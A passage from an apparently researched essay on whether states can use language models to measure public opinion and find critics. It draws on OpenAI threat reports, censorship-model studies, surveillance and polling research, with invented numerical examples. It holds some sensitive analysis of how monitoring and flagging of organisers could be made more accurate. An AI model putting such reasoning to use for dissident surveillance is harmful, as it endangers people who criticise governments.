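| October 2025 | A proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and give warning of trips by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people | Which technology it would use, or whether anybody had used it | Plan |
| June 2026 | Opinion risk assessments on protests, petitioning and police incidents | Which institution the users worked for | Confirmed request |
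| June 2026 | A concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts | Which institution the users worked for | Plan |

The February case is the most detailed. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users who called their tool the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. It was supposed to find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. These claims might be true, but they resemble sales pitches and may be exaggerated.

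The code mostly specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download from Meta, to read the posts. OpenAI therefore saw people preparing and advertising the tool but couldn't have seen it running. Banning the accounts ended their access to OpenAI's help with editing but didn't affect the monitoring model. A model this small would probably also make many mistakes, as its predecessor did with sarcastic Weibo posts.

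OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the activity it covers as the work of individual users, not large-scale adoption by institutions. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't answer either question.

The users described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) wrote like people who worked in public security, but OpenAI couldn't establish whether they did. When they asked ChatGPT to draft a concept for a monitoring system, it wrote about 500 words on storing and managing data but didn't suggest how to collect it.

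The same users had ChatGPT write comments for X in bulk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a separate group that posed as Americans to complain that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, which would fit the industry ChinaFile described. Few real people seem to have engaged with either campaign.

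OpenAI has an interest in how readers see these cases, because it presents its products as "democratic AI" in a contest with China. Only OpenAI can see the conversations, so outsiders can't check how representative its examples are.

### Complaint hotlines and the case for early handling

Chinese officials describe AI as a way to serve people better and deal with problems before they grow. Ji's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, credits AI as a main driver of public safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. A one-year fall could have many causes, and it is weak evidence of whether officials resolved people's complaints. People's Daily Online's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes an assistant for residents of a Shanghai neighbourhood that answers spoken questions and includes both public service maps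 and security maps.

The 12345 hotline, which residents call to complain to their local government, is the best test of the official argument. If a caller reports that a factory hasn't paid its workers for two months, an operator has to decide whether to send the complaint to the labour office, the police or the district government, and a wrong choice can delay it by days. A language model can read the operator's notes and suggest a department.

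Liaoning province has connected DeepSeek to its hotline. According to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, the provincial party newspaper claimed in March 2025 that this helped the government send complaints to the right departments more efficiently. A Guangzhou government page reports that an official in Hohhot announced plans to use DeepSeek first for the complaint hotline and then in other departments, and that at least eight cities had announced some use of DeepSeek by then. Global Times' *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025) shows an operator in Meizhou answering inquiries with the help of a text robot.

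Liaoning claims to be using its system already, while Hohhot's is still planned. Neither government seems to have published figures that would show whether the systems improve complaint handling, such as how many complaints went to the wrong department before and after the change, or how many callers got what they needed. The Jamestown Foundation thinks some local projects are attempts to attract attention and may be more symbolic than substantive.

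There is better evidence that complaints can influence local governments even when no language model is used. People's Daily Online runs a message board where citizens write to local leaders. MacroPolo's *How Beijing Embraces Public Opinion to Govern and Control* cites a study covering 2008 to 2013, which found that cities with more messages gave social welfare more space in their annual reports and tended to improve coverage of *dibao*, a benefit for poor households. These cities may differ in other ways, so the messages may not have caused all of this. Experiments provide stronger evidence that officials sometimes respond to individual demands.

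Hotline complaints usually include a phone number and often a name. The government needs these to solve the problem, but it could also use them to find people who complain repeatedly. "Early handling" might mean paying the factory workers quickly or visiting them before they can organise a protest.

### Russia, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia

Russia monitors both the public mood and individual critics. In February 2023 several news organisations, including iStories and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published internal documents that Belarusian hackers had taken from a branch of Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator. The documents confirm that its staff searched for insults to Vladimir Putin and compiled reports on protest moods for the security services.

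That month the regulator also announced the launch of Oculus, a program that searches images and videos for banned content, including calls for illegal protests. It claimed that Oculus could check more than 200,000 images a day. A second program, Vepr, was supposed to detect growing "tension" online. Neither program proves that Russia uses language models to measure opinion, because Oculus recognises images and the evidence for Vepr, from early 2023, shows only a plan.

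Russian officials also monitor social media to answer complaints. A system called Incident Management collects posts about problems such as potholes and uncleared snow and passes them to the responsible regional officials, who reply to the people who posted them. This use is confirmed because the replies are publicly visible. Residents may well get snow cleared this way, but they can still be prosecuted for criticising the war.

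Vietnam's information minister claimed in parliament in 2018 that a new monitoring unit could read and categorise up to 100 million news items a day. In 2017, a general had revealed that the army also had more than 10,000 people countering "wrong" views online.

Saudi Arabia found a way to identify critics without advanced software. Anyone could read the critics' posts, but the Saudi government needed an insider at Twitter to learn who had written them. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors had shown that he accepted money and a luxury watch for passing on information about users.

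## Can a state read opinions that people are afraid to express?

The Saudi government only needed its critics' names, because they had already posted what they thought. Many people who dislike a repressive government say nothing in public, or praise it. A language model that labels posts will miss opinions that people don't post, and it will usually count insincere praise as support.

### Why a hated government can look secure

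The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that revolutions surprise almost everybody because of preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled the country 16 months later. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. That spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

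In Kuran's model, people choosing a side in public weigh how others will treat them, which depends on how many people are already on each side, and the discomfort of misrepresenting what they really think. Somebody who hates the government will therefore join the opposition while it is still small, and somebody who mildly dislikes it will wait until more people have joined.

Imagine ten people who all privately dislike their government. The first criticises it whatever the others do. The second will speak out only after two others have, the third also needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person speaks, so the government seems to have 90 percent support. Then the price of bread rises, and the second person becomes angry enough to speak after only one other has. Two critics are enough for the third person, three are enough for the fourth,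 and soon all ten are speaking.

A model that labelled every public statement correctly would have measured 10 percent opposition one week and 100 percent the next, although only one person's feelings had changed. Kuran later used the same account to explain the fall of communism in 1989. According to *Now out of Never*, East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled each other as well as their rulers.

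### The dictator's dilemma

Romania's Communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was one of those rulers. In December 1989 party officials gathered a crowd in Bucharest to hear him condemn unrest in another city. Video shows his shock when the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argued that a ruler can't use force to find out what people really think. The more they fear the ruler, the less they reveal, so a powerful ruler has more reason to feel insecure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, accept that repression hides discontent but doubt that it always makes the ruler less safe. Repression also makes a crackdown easier, because the police are already in place. A ruler's safety also depends on what the opposition believes, and the opposition, like the ruler, has to judge whether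 cheering crowds are sincere.

Their model can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a ruler has a 30 percent chance of being popular. People always applaud a popular ruler, and they applaud an unpopular one if they are frightened enough. If they would applaud an unpopular ruler half the time, then:

Chance that an applauded ruler is popular = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46 percent

Suppose also that the opposition will rise up if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the ruler is unpopular, and that an uprising succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and hasn't cracked down first.

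| Chance that people applaud an unpopular ruler | Chance that an applauded ruler is popular | Opposition, if there is no crackdown | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Stays at home | Does nothing and survives |
| 50% | 46% | Rises up | Gambles that the applause is real, if a crackdown is expensive |
| 90% | 32% | Rises up | Cracks down, if that has become cheap |

The ruler in the first row has no dilemma after hearing applause. There is still a 19 percent chance that the applause is false, but the opposition finds it convincing enough to stay at home. Gehlbach and colleagues argue that partly free elections can have the same effect, because a ruler's victory can persuade opponents that resistance is hopeless, even if fraud sometimes explains the win.

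A secret dashboard can't persuade the opposition, but it could help the ruler in the second and third rows decide whether a crackdown was necessary, if it could distinguish real support from fear. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the ruler and the opposition have the same information.

### How much do people hide?

Researchers can estimate how much people hide with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has had to say so individually.

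Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that about 90 percent of Chinese respondents supported the party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 percent in list experiments. Timothy Frye and colleagues found a smaller gap in Russia in 2015, where list experiments put support for Vladimir Putin within about 10 points of the direct answers. List experiments are imprecise, and some frightened people probably lie in them too.

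In a survey of 523 Chinese social media users, *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) found that 90.4 percent said they censored themselves at least a little. Some did so to keep their posts or accounts from being deleted, and others to avoid a police summons. The figure includes everyone from people who avoid one word to people who never mention politics, so it is a poor measure of how much opinion goes unexpressed.

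People in democracies also become more careful when they think somebody is watching, though the effect is harder to measure. Jonathon Penney studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government, and found a drop of only a few percent. Neither study had a comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the surveillance, so other causes, such as changes in news coverage of terrorism, could explain part of the drop.

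Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided that problem with a randomised experiment on 255 Americans. She reminded some of them about government monitoring, then asked everyone whether they would comment on a Facebook post about air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to comment if they considered the monitoring justified and thought their opinion was in the minority. But the sample was small, and people don't always do what they say they would.

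The type of surveillance also matters. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment in two regions of China, in which learning about digital surveillance damaged students' trust in other people less than learning about human informants did. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) notes that software is also easier to disguise. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that people grow used to digital surveillance and that its effect on everyday obedience fades. If so, they may also become less guarded in what they write, which would make monitoring more informative over time.

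### What fear does to the count

Suppose 60 percent of adults oppose their government, and that this never changes. Only their willingness to post does.

| | Opponents who post | Supporters who post | Opposition on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| After a wave of arrests | 1% | 10% | 13% |
| During a crisis | 8% | 10% | 55% |

An official who trusted the dashboard would conclude that the arrests had won people over. Checking a sample by hand wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every label is correct. The crisis then seems to double or quadruple the opposition within days, mostly because existing opponents have become less afraid to speak.

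Selection bias affects any count of posts, but repression makes it worse in two ways. Repression silences one side much more than the other, and the government's own actions change how many people stay silent.

### Yang's study of censorship models

Fear can also make censorship software less accurate. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". If people stopped posting demands for a leader's resignation years ago because their accounts were being banned, a censorship model will have few such posts to learn from. When thousands of people write them during a crisis, the model may not detect them.

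Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested this. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which is close to what censors use. The model was less accurate where there had been more repression, and the drop was larger during political crises. Training on more Chinese posts barely improved accuracy, because the people who wrote them were also censoring themselves. Adding Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved it significantly.

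Data from free countries therefore gives censors some of the examples they can't collect at home, but it is an imperfect substitute. Law points out that people on Weibo use puns and allusions that seldom appear on Western platforms, and that in academic simulations the imported data didn't make up for the bias in domestic data. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that they don't teach the censors more code words.

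Yang measured how well a model censors, not how well it estimates opinion, but the same weakness would distort an estimate. In the table above, opponents write 55 percent of the posts during the crisis. If the model recognised only half of those and counted the rest as supportive, the dashboard would show 27 percent, barely more than in an ordinary month, and the ruler would miss the surge.

### Do general-purpose models solve the data problem?

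Yang tested a specialised model trained on labelled posts. A general-purpose language model is trained on text from many countries, so its training data already includes much of the outside material that improved accuracy in his study. It also needs fewer labelled examples. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that only a few labelled samples could be enough to build a tool for finding political dissent.

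New code words should also be easier to handle with language models than with older models. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, according to Law. To teach an older model the reference, developers would have needed to collect and label posts about it and then retrain the model. An official can explain the reference to a language model in one sentence, but someone still has to notice it first.

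Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They tested ten models and found that these could distinguish criticism of a government from attempts to organise people, even when they refused to help with either. That distinction is one of the most useful to a censor. Chinese-developed models were also much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country. If a police force used such a model without modifying it, the model might refuse to discuss some of the posts it was supposed to sort.

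Censorship affects the training text of general-purpose models too. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained models of word meaning on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two sets of models associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, reports that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million, so a developer who trains on everything available in Chinese gets mostly the government-approved version.

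Nobody seems to have repeated Yang's test with a current general-purpose model. Such a model would very likely do better on the posts people write, given how much these models have improved at other labelling tasks. But no model can read posts that people are too afraid to write, so a government with a perfect model would still get the figures in the table.

### The threshold problem

A government that wants to find opponents, rather than count them, must decide how suspicious someone has to look before the police investigate. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Lowering this threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government.

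Choosing a threshold is hard because organisers are rare, just as real threats are rare among posts about ICE. Suppose a country has 100 million social media users, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. A program that catches 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would list 900 organisers and about 100,000 people who are not organising protests. The table shows what might happen at other thresholds, also using invented rates.

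| Threshold | Organisers caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1,010 |
| Medium | 900 | 100,000 | 111 |
| High | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic seems too strong. A better program could flag the same 900 organisers and fewer innocent people. The police can also check the list before acting on it. If they had a language model read the full posting history of everybody flagged, and it kept 90 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of the others, the list would shrink to 810 organisers and 1,000 innocent people. In practice the second check would do less well, because the model could misread the same jokes as the first program.

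A state might even be able to check the original list by hand. At one hour per person, about 50 officers would need a year to finish, and that is few for a country that already employs large numbers of people to read what is posted online. But the organisers might well hold their protest before the officers finish.

Their other two arguments are stronger. The first is that people change their behaviour once they know what the program looks for, for example by moving to private chats. The second is that officials manipulate the data. Local officials may hide unrest to seem competent, or exaggerate threats to seem vigilant. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The national system would then have shown a false outbreak among people who were trying to get their money back.

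Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe a cycle of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people revolt and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is the end of China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022, after demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the movement had grown for months despite extensive censorship and surveillance. But the protesters were angrier about lockdowns than about false alarms, and officials were also worried about the economy. The episode shows that monitoring can fail to prevent protest, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold was to blame.

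### Surveillance and arrests in Chinese counties

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that the threshold problem matters less when police already know whom they are looking for. Xu's 2020 article gives the best evidence that surveillance can help a government in such cases. Xu argues that rulers who can't identify their most determined opponents have to keep everyone else content, for example with welfare. Once they can identify those opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone else content.

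Xu could test this because China introduced a police surveillance system called the Golden Shield at different times in different places. The first phase included population databases, identity checks in hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police. Xu compared changes in spending between counties that had finished the first phase by 2005 and counties that hadn't. Security spending rose by an extra 3.6 to 11.6 percent in the early counties, depending on the statistical method.

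The finding on arrests comes from a later phase, which added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than the others did. The average was only 0.13, so arrests almost doubled. Across all the pilot counties, that is roughly 60 extra recorded arrests a year.

Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early. The camera counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and a 4.7 percent smaller grain harvest than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. Xu found no clear effect on the number of school pupils or welfare centres.

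The results on public goods are less convincing than those on arrests. The smaller harvests in the pilot counties could be due to local governments cutting their support for farmers, as Xu believes, but those counties may also have been urbanising faster. For arrests, cause and effect could run the other way, because Chinese localities tend to spend more on digital surveillance after they have had many protests, whatever the protesters were demanding. However, Xu found that earlier arrests didn't predict which counties got cameras, and that arrests had previously followed similar trends in the counties that got them and those that didn't.

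By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people may have learned to hide. The two explanations have opposite implications for a ruler, and the data can't distinguish between them.

Cameras and ticket records help police find people who have already made their views known, often by petitioning or organising, but none of this shows that police can read hidden opinions.

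### Predicting protests

Protests are easier to detect than private opposition, because organisers have to tell people where to go. Between 2009 and 2013, Weibo users wrote around 4 million posts that mentioned protests or strikes. The posts came in bursts around real events, and many discussed causes such as unpaid wages and corruption. Economists found that they could use the posts to predict many of the events a day ahead.

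A day is enough time to send police or pay the wages. The government doesn't need to know who wrote each post, and a false alarm may only waste a police shift. The people posting don't have to be representative either, as long as posts about a strike increase before it happens.

Those results come from a period when Weibo was much freer. If organisers have since moved to private groups, public posts will give less warning. In 2022, protesters also held up blank sheets of paper to avoid giving censors any words to search for.

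### Complaints that people want officials to read

People have good reason to be honest with a government when they want something from it. In their experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Chinese county governments for help in obtaining *dibao*, the benefit for poor households, and about a third replied. The researchers randomly added a sentence to some requests. A hint that people might act together, or a threat to complain to higher officials, raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Saying that the writer was a loyal party member made no clear difference.

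County governments therefore responded to pressure from below and from above. Officials must have read these messages closely enough to notice a threat. Staff also typically send the county's leaders regular summaries of complaints, which a language model could easily write.

### Which opinions remain readable?

A government can learn most from complaints that are safe to make. People who want a benefit, a repaired road or the wages they are owed gain nothing by hiding what they want. Earlier research on Chinese censorship, summarised by Liu and colleagues, found that even harsh criticism often stayed online, while censors were much quicker to delete posts that could lead people to act together. A language model could sort the safe complaints by subject and place, probably with useful results, but those results would still underrepresent people who fear the official they want to complain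 about.

A state can read anger about a sudden event for a short time, as it could after the death of Li Wenliang, when so many people spoke at once that individuals did not feel exposed. It can also read plans for a protest if the organisers have to recruit strangers in public.

Support for the ruler is the hardest opinion to read, because both supporters and frightened opponents express it. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, jeers prove that the ruler is unpopular, which makes them much more informative than applause. A government could therefore treat a rise in criticism as a real warning, but it should check whether people have become more afraid before taking a fall as good news.

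Monitoring individuals makes public opinion harder to read, because each police visit to a critic gives others a reason to keep quiet. Xu points out that rulers can limit this effect by making arrests less visible, so that other people go on talking.

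## Does knowing opinion better make elected governments more accountable or less?

An elected government can learn more from what its citizens write than a repressive government can, because they can usually criticise it safely. It also has more reason to act on what it learns, since they can vote it out. Researchers disagree about whether a government that knows exactly what voters think of it will serve them better or find it easier to ignore them.

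### The case for listening between elections

The hopeful argument begins with how little an election tells the winner:

1. Voters make one choice every few years, and it has to cover taxes, hospitals, heating bills and the candidates' honesty all at once.
2. The winners can't tell from the result which of their policies people wanted. If they make a mistake in their first year, voters may have to wait several more years to punish it.
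3. In the meantime, ministers hear mainly from lobbyists and organised campaigns.
4. A language model that reads complaints and posts from everybody else could alert ministers to the mistake within days.
5. Ministers want to be re-elected, so they will correct it.

There is good evidence that politicians misjudge public opinion. In 2014 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of American politicians, who greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2019 that senior congressional aides made similar mistakes, and that aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger ones.

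It's less certain that better information changes what politicians do. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of opinion in their districts, only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

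People may also write differently once they know that ministers are reading. Suppose somebody wants a heating cap of £100 a month and expects the government to choose £110. If ministers consulted only ten people, claiming to want £80 might push the cap too low. Among a million replies, one exaggeration moves the result too little to carry that risk, so everybody has a reason to exaggerate. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) describes models in which honest answers become impossible to sustain as a poll grows. In some of these models, moderates may still answer honestly, which can be enough for a moderate government to work out the truth. The government would have to allow for the exaggeration, which a plain count of posts doesn't do.

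### Whose opinion does policy follow?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979 with what the government did afterwards. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Chance alone would produce a match half the time, so this is modest evidence of responsiveness. According to research reviewed in *Government polling in times of crises* (Schnatterer and Durovic, 2025), European governments are also at least moderately responsive, but more so on some issues than on others.

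Shapiro later became more pessimistic. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, he and Jacobs argue that American politicians had become less responsive to public opinion by the 1990s. Their most striking example is Bill Clinton's impeachment. About two-thirds of Americans opposed removing him and preferred a formal reprimand, but the House of Representatives impeached him without allowing a vote on a reprimand. Jacobs and Shapiro think politicians had come to care more about party activists, who donate and volunteer, than about the average voter, except shortly before a presidential election.

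Income may matter as well. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy proposals and found that, once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's view made almost no difference to whether a proposal was adopted. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same proposals and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of them. The rich got their way on 53 percent of the rest, which is a small advantage. Still, people who get what they want because the rich want it too don't have much power of their own.

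Measuring public opinion better would help poorer citizens if governments neglect them because they don't know what these citizens want, but it would help much less if the reason is that poorer citizens donate and vote less often than richer ones. Governments might not even learn what poorer citizens want by counting social media posts, since that leaves out everyone who doesn't post.

### How uncertainty can protect voters

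In a 1986 model by the political scientist John Ferejohn, voters can't see what officials do, so they judge officials by results and re-elect anyone who meets a certain standard. An official who knows the standard does just enough to meet it.

One argument is that knowing opinion better makes elected governments less accountable. Most governments have some aims that voters don't share, such as rewarding a loyal industry, and they make concessions to voters until they feel safe. A government that is unsure of its support concedes more than it needs to, and voters benefit from the excess. If it can measure its support precisely, and nobody else can, it can stop conceding sooner.

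A hypothetical government wants to be 95 percent sure that more than half of voters support it. If its measurement errors follow a bell curve, its measured support must exceed 50 percent by 1.645 times its typical error. With a typical error of 6 points, that margin is about 10 points, so the government will keep making concessions until its measured support reaches 60 percent. With a typical error of 2 points, the margin is about 3 points, so it can stop at 53 percent.

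Opinion can also change between the measurement and the election, and no current measurement removes that uncertainty. The last column of the table assumes a typical change of 5 points, independent of the measurement error.

| Typical measurement error | Margin if the election is today | Margin if opinion may still change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 2 points | 3 points | 9 points |
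| Saved by better measurement | 7 points | 4 points |

The saving is therefore smaller when the election is far away. It is also smaller for a government that already commissions good polls, because a random sample of 1,000 people has a typical error of only 1.6 points, and a count of posts is usually less accurate. Language models seem more likely to reduce uncertainty about things governments rarely poll on, such as how one town feels about a bus route. A government might then learn exactly how little it needs to concede on thousands of small decisions.

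Better information can also make a government concede more. If its real support is 47 percent and it believes it is 60, it will concede nothing and lose. With an accurate measurement, it would see the danger in time to change course. Research on American presidents suggests that both effects are real. Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise. Presidents in the middle, who had most to gain from a few extra points, followed opinion more closely. Accurate measurement would let governments concede less when they are safer than they had thought, and push them to concede more when they are in more danger.

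Competition between parties complicates the argument further, because less accurate polls can leave voters better off. Suppose the typical voter wants a heating cap of £100 today but will want either £90 or £110 by election day. If two parties have perfect polls, both promise £100, and the cap will be £10 away from what the voter wants whoever wins. If their polls are slightly off and they promise £95 and £105, the voter can choose the closer one and be only £5 away.

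Bernhardt and colleagues use roughly this reasoning to conclude that better polling helps voters up to a point and then harms them. In their model, voters are also better off when each party keeps its polls private, because shared figures make the parties more alike. But the model assumes that parties care only about winning, and a government with aims of its own could use the same secrecy to concede less to voters.

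Detailed data can also affect who receives the concessions. *Should Politicians be Informed?* (Senkov and Samsonov, 2024) models two politicians who compete by promising a local benefit, such as a hospital. Poorer voters value the benefit more and lean towards the challenger. If money is tight, an incumbent with data on voters offers the benefit to the challenger's poorer supporters, and the challenger can't afford to win them back, so the benefit goes to people who need it.

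If money is plentiful, both politicians target swing voters instead. Suppose the benefit is worth half as much to the poorest voter as having their preferred party in power. By the model's formulas, the incumbent's swing voters are then 10 percent of the electorate, and only they receive anything. Without the data, the politicians would have to make broader promises. The result depends on the assumption that need and party loyalty go together, which is truer in some countries than in others.

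### Changing the words instead of the policy

Eisinger writes in *Seeking Autonomy* that every American president since Franklin Roosevelt except Harry Truman has polled citizens privately. They have often been secretive about it. Kennedy kept his polls in a safe at his brother's house, and Nixon withheld his even from the Republican National Committee.

Roosevelt's adviser Hadley Cantril compared the president to a general reading intelligence reports. Sudman writes that, as far as Cantril knew, Roosevelt never changed his goals because the public opposed them. Roosevelt used polls to plan how to reach them. When one survey showed that farmers knew little about his farm programme, Cantril advised him to explain it in simple words.

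In what Jacobs and Shapiro call "crafted talk", politicians who have already chosen a policy use polls and focus groups to find the words and arguments most likely to win support for it, so that they appear responsive without changing course. This is less innocent than explaining a policy clearly, which is part of being accountable for it. Political consultants from both parties admitted that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

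Druckman and Jacobs found a similar pattern in the archives of Johnson, Nixon and Reagan. In *Who Governs?*, they argue that presidents largely ignored most citizens' policy views in favour of those of affluent and well-connected people, and encouraged the public to focus on their personalities. Reagan used polls to work out how to appeal to voters through his personal charm while pursuing policies that many of them disagreed with.

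However, crafted talk often fails. Support for Clinton's health care plan fell by about 20 points between September 1993 and the following summer, despite the White House's research on how to present it. Opponents had an easier task because they only had to make people nervous about change. In an interview excerpted by MinnPost (2015), Druckman and Jacobs told the political scientist John Sides that presidents repeatedly failed to shift opinion as they had planned. Reagan had to abandon a proposal to make Social Security, the state pension, voluntary after polls revealed a backlash. In that case private polling did make a president more responsive, though only after he had made the proposal.

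The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Germany. A Green politician, Malte Spitz, sued the government and obtained 125 confidential reports on public opinion that officials had sent to Angela Merkel and her cabinet between 2009 and 2013. Hager and Hilbig's *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* compares ministers' speeches, articles and press releases from shortly before and shortly after each report. Officials couldn't easily control exactly when a report was ready, so a sudden change in what ministers said was probably due to the report.

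After a report arrived, ministers' language became slightly more similar to it, and their positions moved towards majority opinion by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The effect faded quickly. Ministers changed only their language on subjects prominent in the news, but changed their positions on less prominent ones, perhaps because fewer people would notice.

Hager and Hilbig interpret this as responsiveness, but they measured what ministers said, and ministers who used opinion research only to choose their wording would also come to sound more like the public. Merkel's policy changes are better evidence of responsiveness. According to *Why governments want to learn about citizens' preferences* (Durovic and Schnatterer, 2026), she reversed course on nuclear power, conscription and same-sex marriage, mostly in line with public opinion.

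Durovic and Schnatterer also studied every question the German government commissioned between 2013 and 2021. The government asked more about its own priorities in the first three months after an election, and more about voters' worries in the last three months before the next one. It also asked fewer questions about issues on which voters already trusted Merkel's party. A government that wanted only to correct its mistakes would presumably ask about voters' worries just as often in the middle of its term.

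Language models could make crafted talk easier, because one system can find the phrases that worry people, draft a reply and measure the reaction. British officials who followed online reactions to the Syria air strikes were already using monitoring more for communication than for policy. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. The history of private polling suggests that governments will often overestimate how much opinion they can manufacture.

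### Following opinion against better knowledge

A government can also follow opinion too closely. Suppose that a popular heating cap is up for a decision and the minister has evidence that it would cause shortages. Voters think there is a 60 percent chance that the cap is the right policy. They believe that a good minister always chooses correctly and a poor one does so 70 percent of the time, and they initially consider theirs equally likely to be either. (All these numbers are invented.)

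| The minister's choice | What voters learn before the election | Chance, in their view, that the minister is good |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces the cap | Nothing | 53% |
| Rejects the cap | Nothing | 47% |
| Introduces the cap | It causes shortages | 0% |
| Rejects the cap | It would have caused shortages | 59% |

If voters won't learn before the election that rejecting the cap was right, rejecting it makes the minister look worse. Against an opponent who voters think has a 50 percent chance of being good, the minister wins only by introducing the cap. Economists call this pandering. Stanford GSB (2011) sums up the advice to an ambitious politician as "When in doubt, do the popular thing."

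A minister whose opponent is rated at 30 percent by voters can follow the evidence and still win, while one whose opponent is rated at 80 percent will lose either way. That fits what Canes-Wrone and Shotts found about popular and unpopular presidents. To pander, a minister has to know which choice is popular and how close the contest is. Constant measurement provides both, even on technical questions where ministers would once have had little but the evidence to go on.

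Theorists disagree about whether elections always encourage pandering. In the model in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024), candidates with private information about which policy works can instead have an incentive to exaggerate it, because voters would favour the more extreme proposal if each candidate simply proposed what their information suggested. Whether candidates pander or exaggerate, voters do no better than if they could use only one candidate's information.

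Jacobs and Shapiro object to the word "pandering" because politicians use it to make ordinary responsiveness sound shameful. They think governments should generally do what the public wants, with exceptions such as Roosevelt's decision to arm merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War. Their objection is reasonable when the public and the government know the same facts. It is weaker in the heating example, where voters would reject the cap if they saw the minister's evidence.

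### A private figure as a mandate

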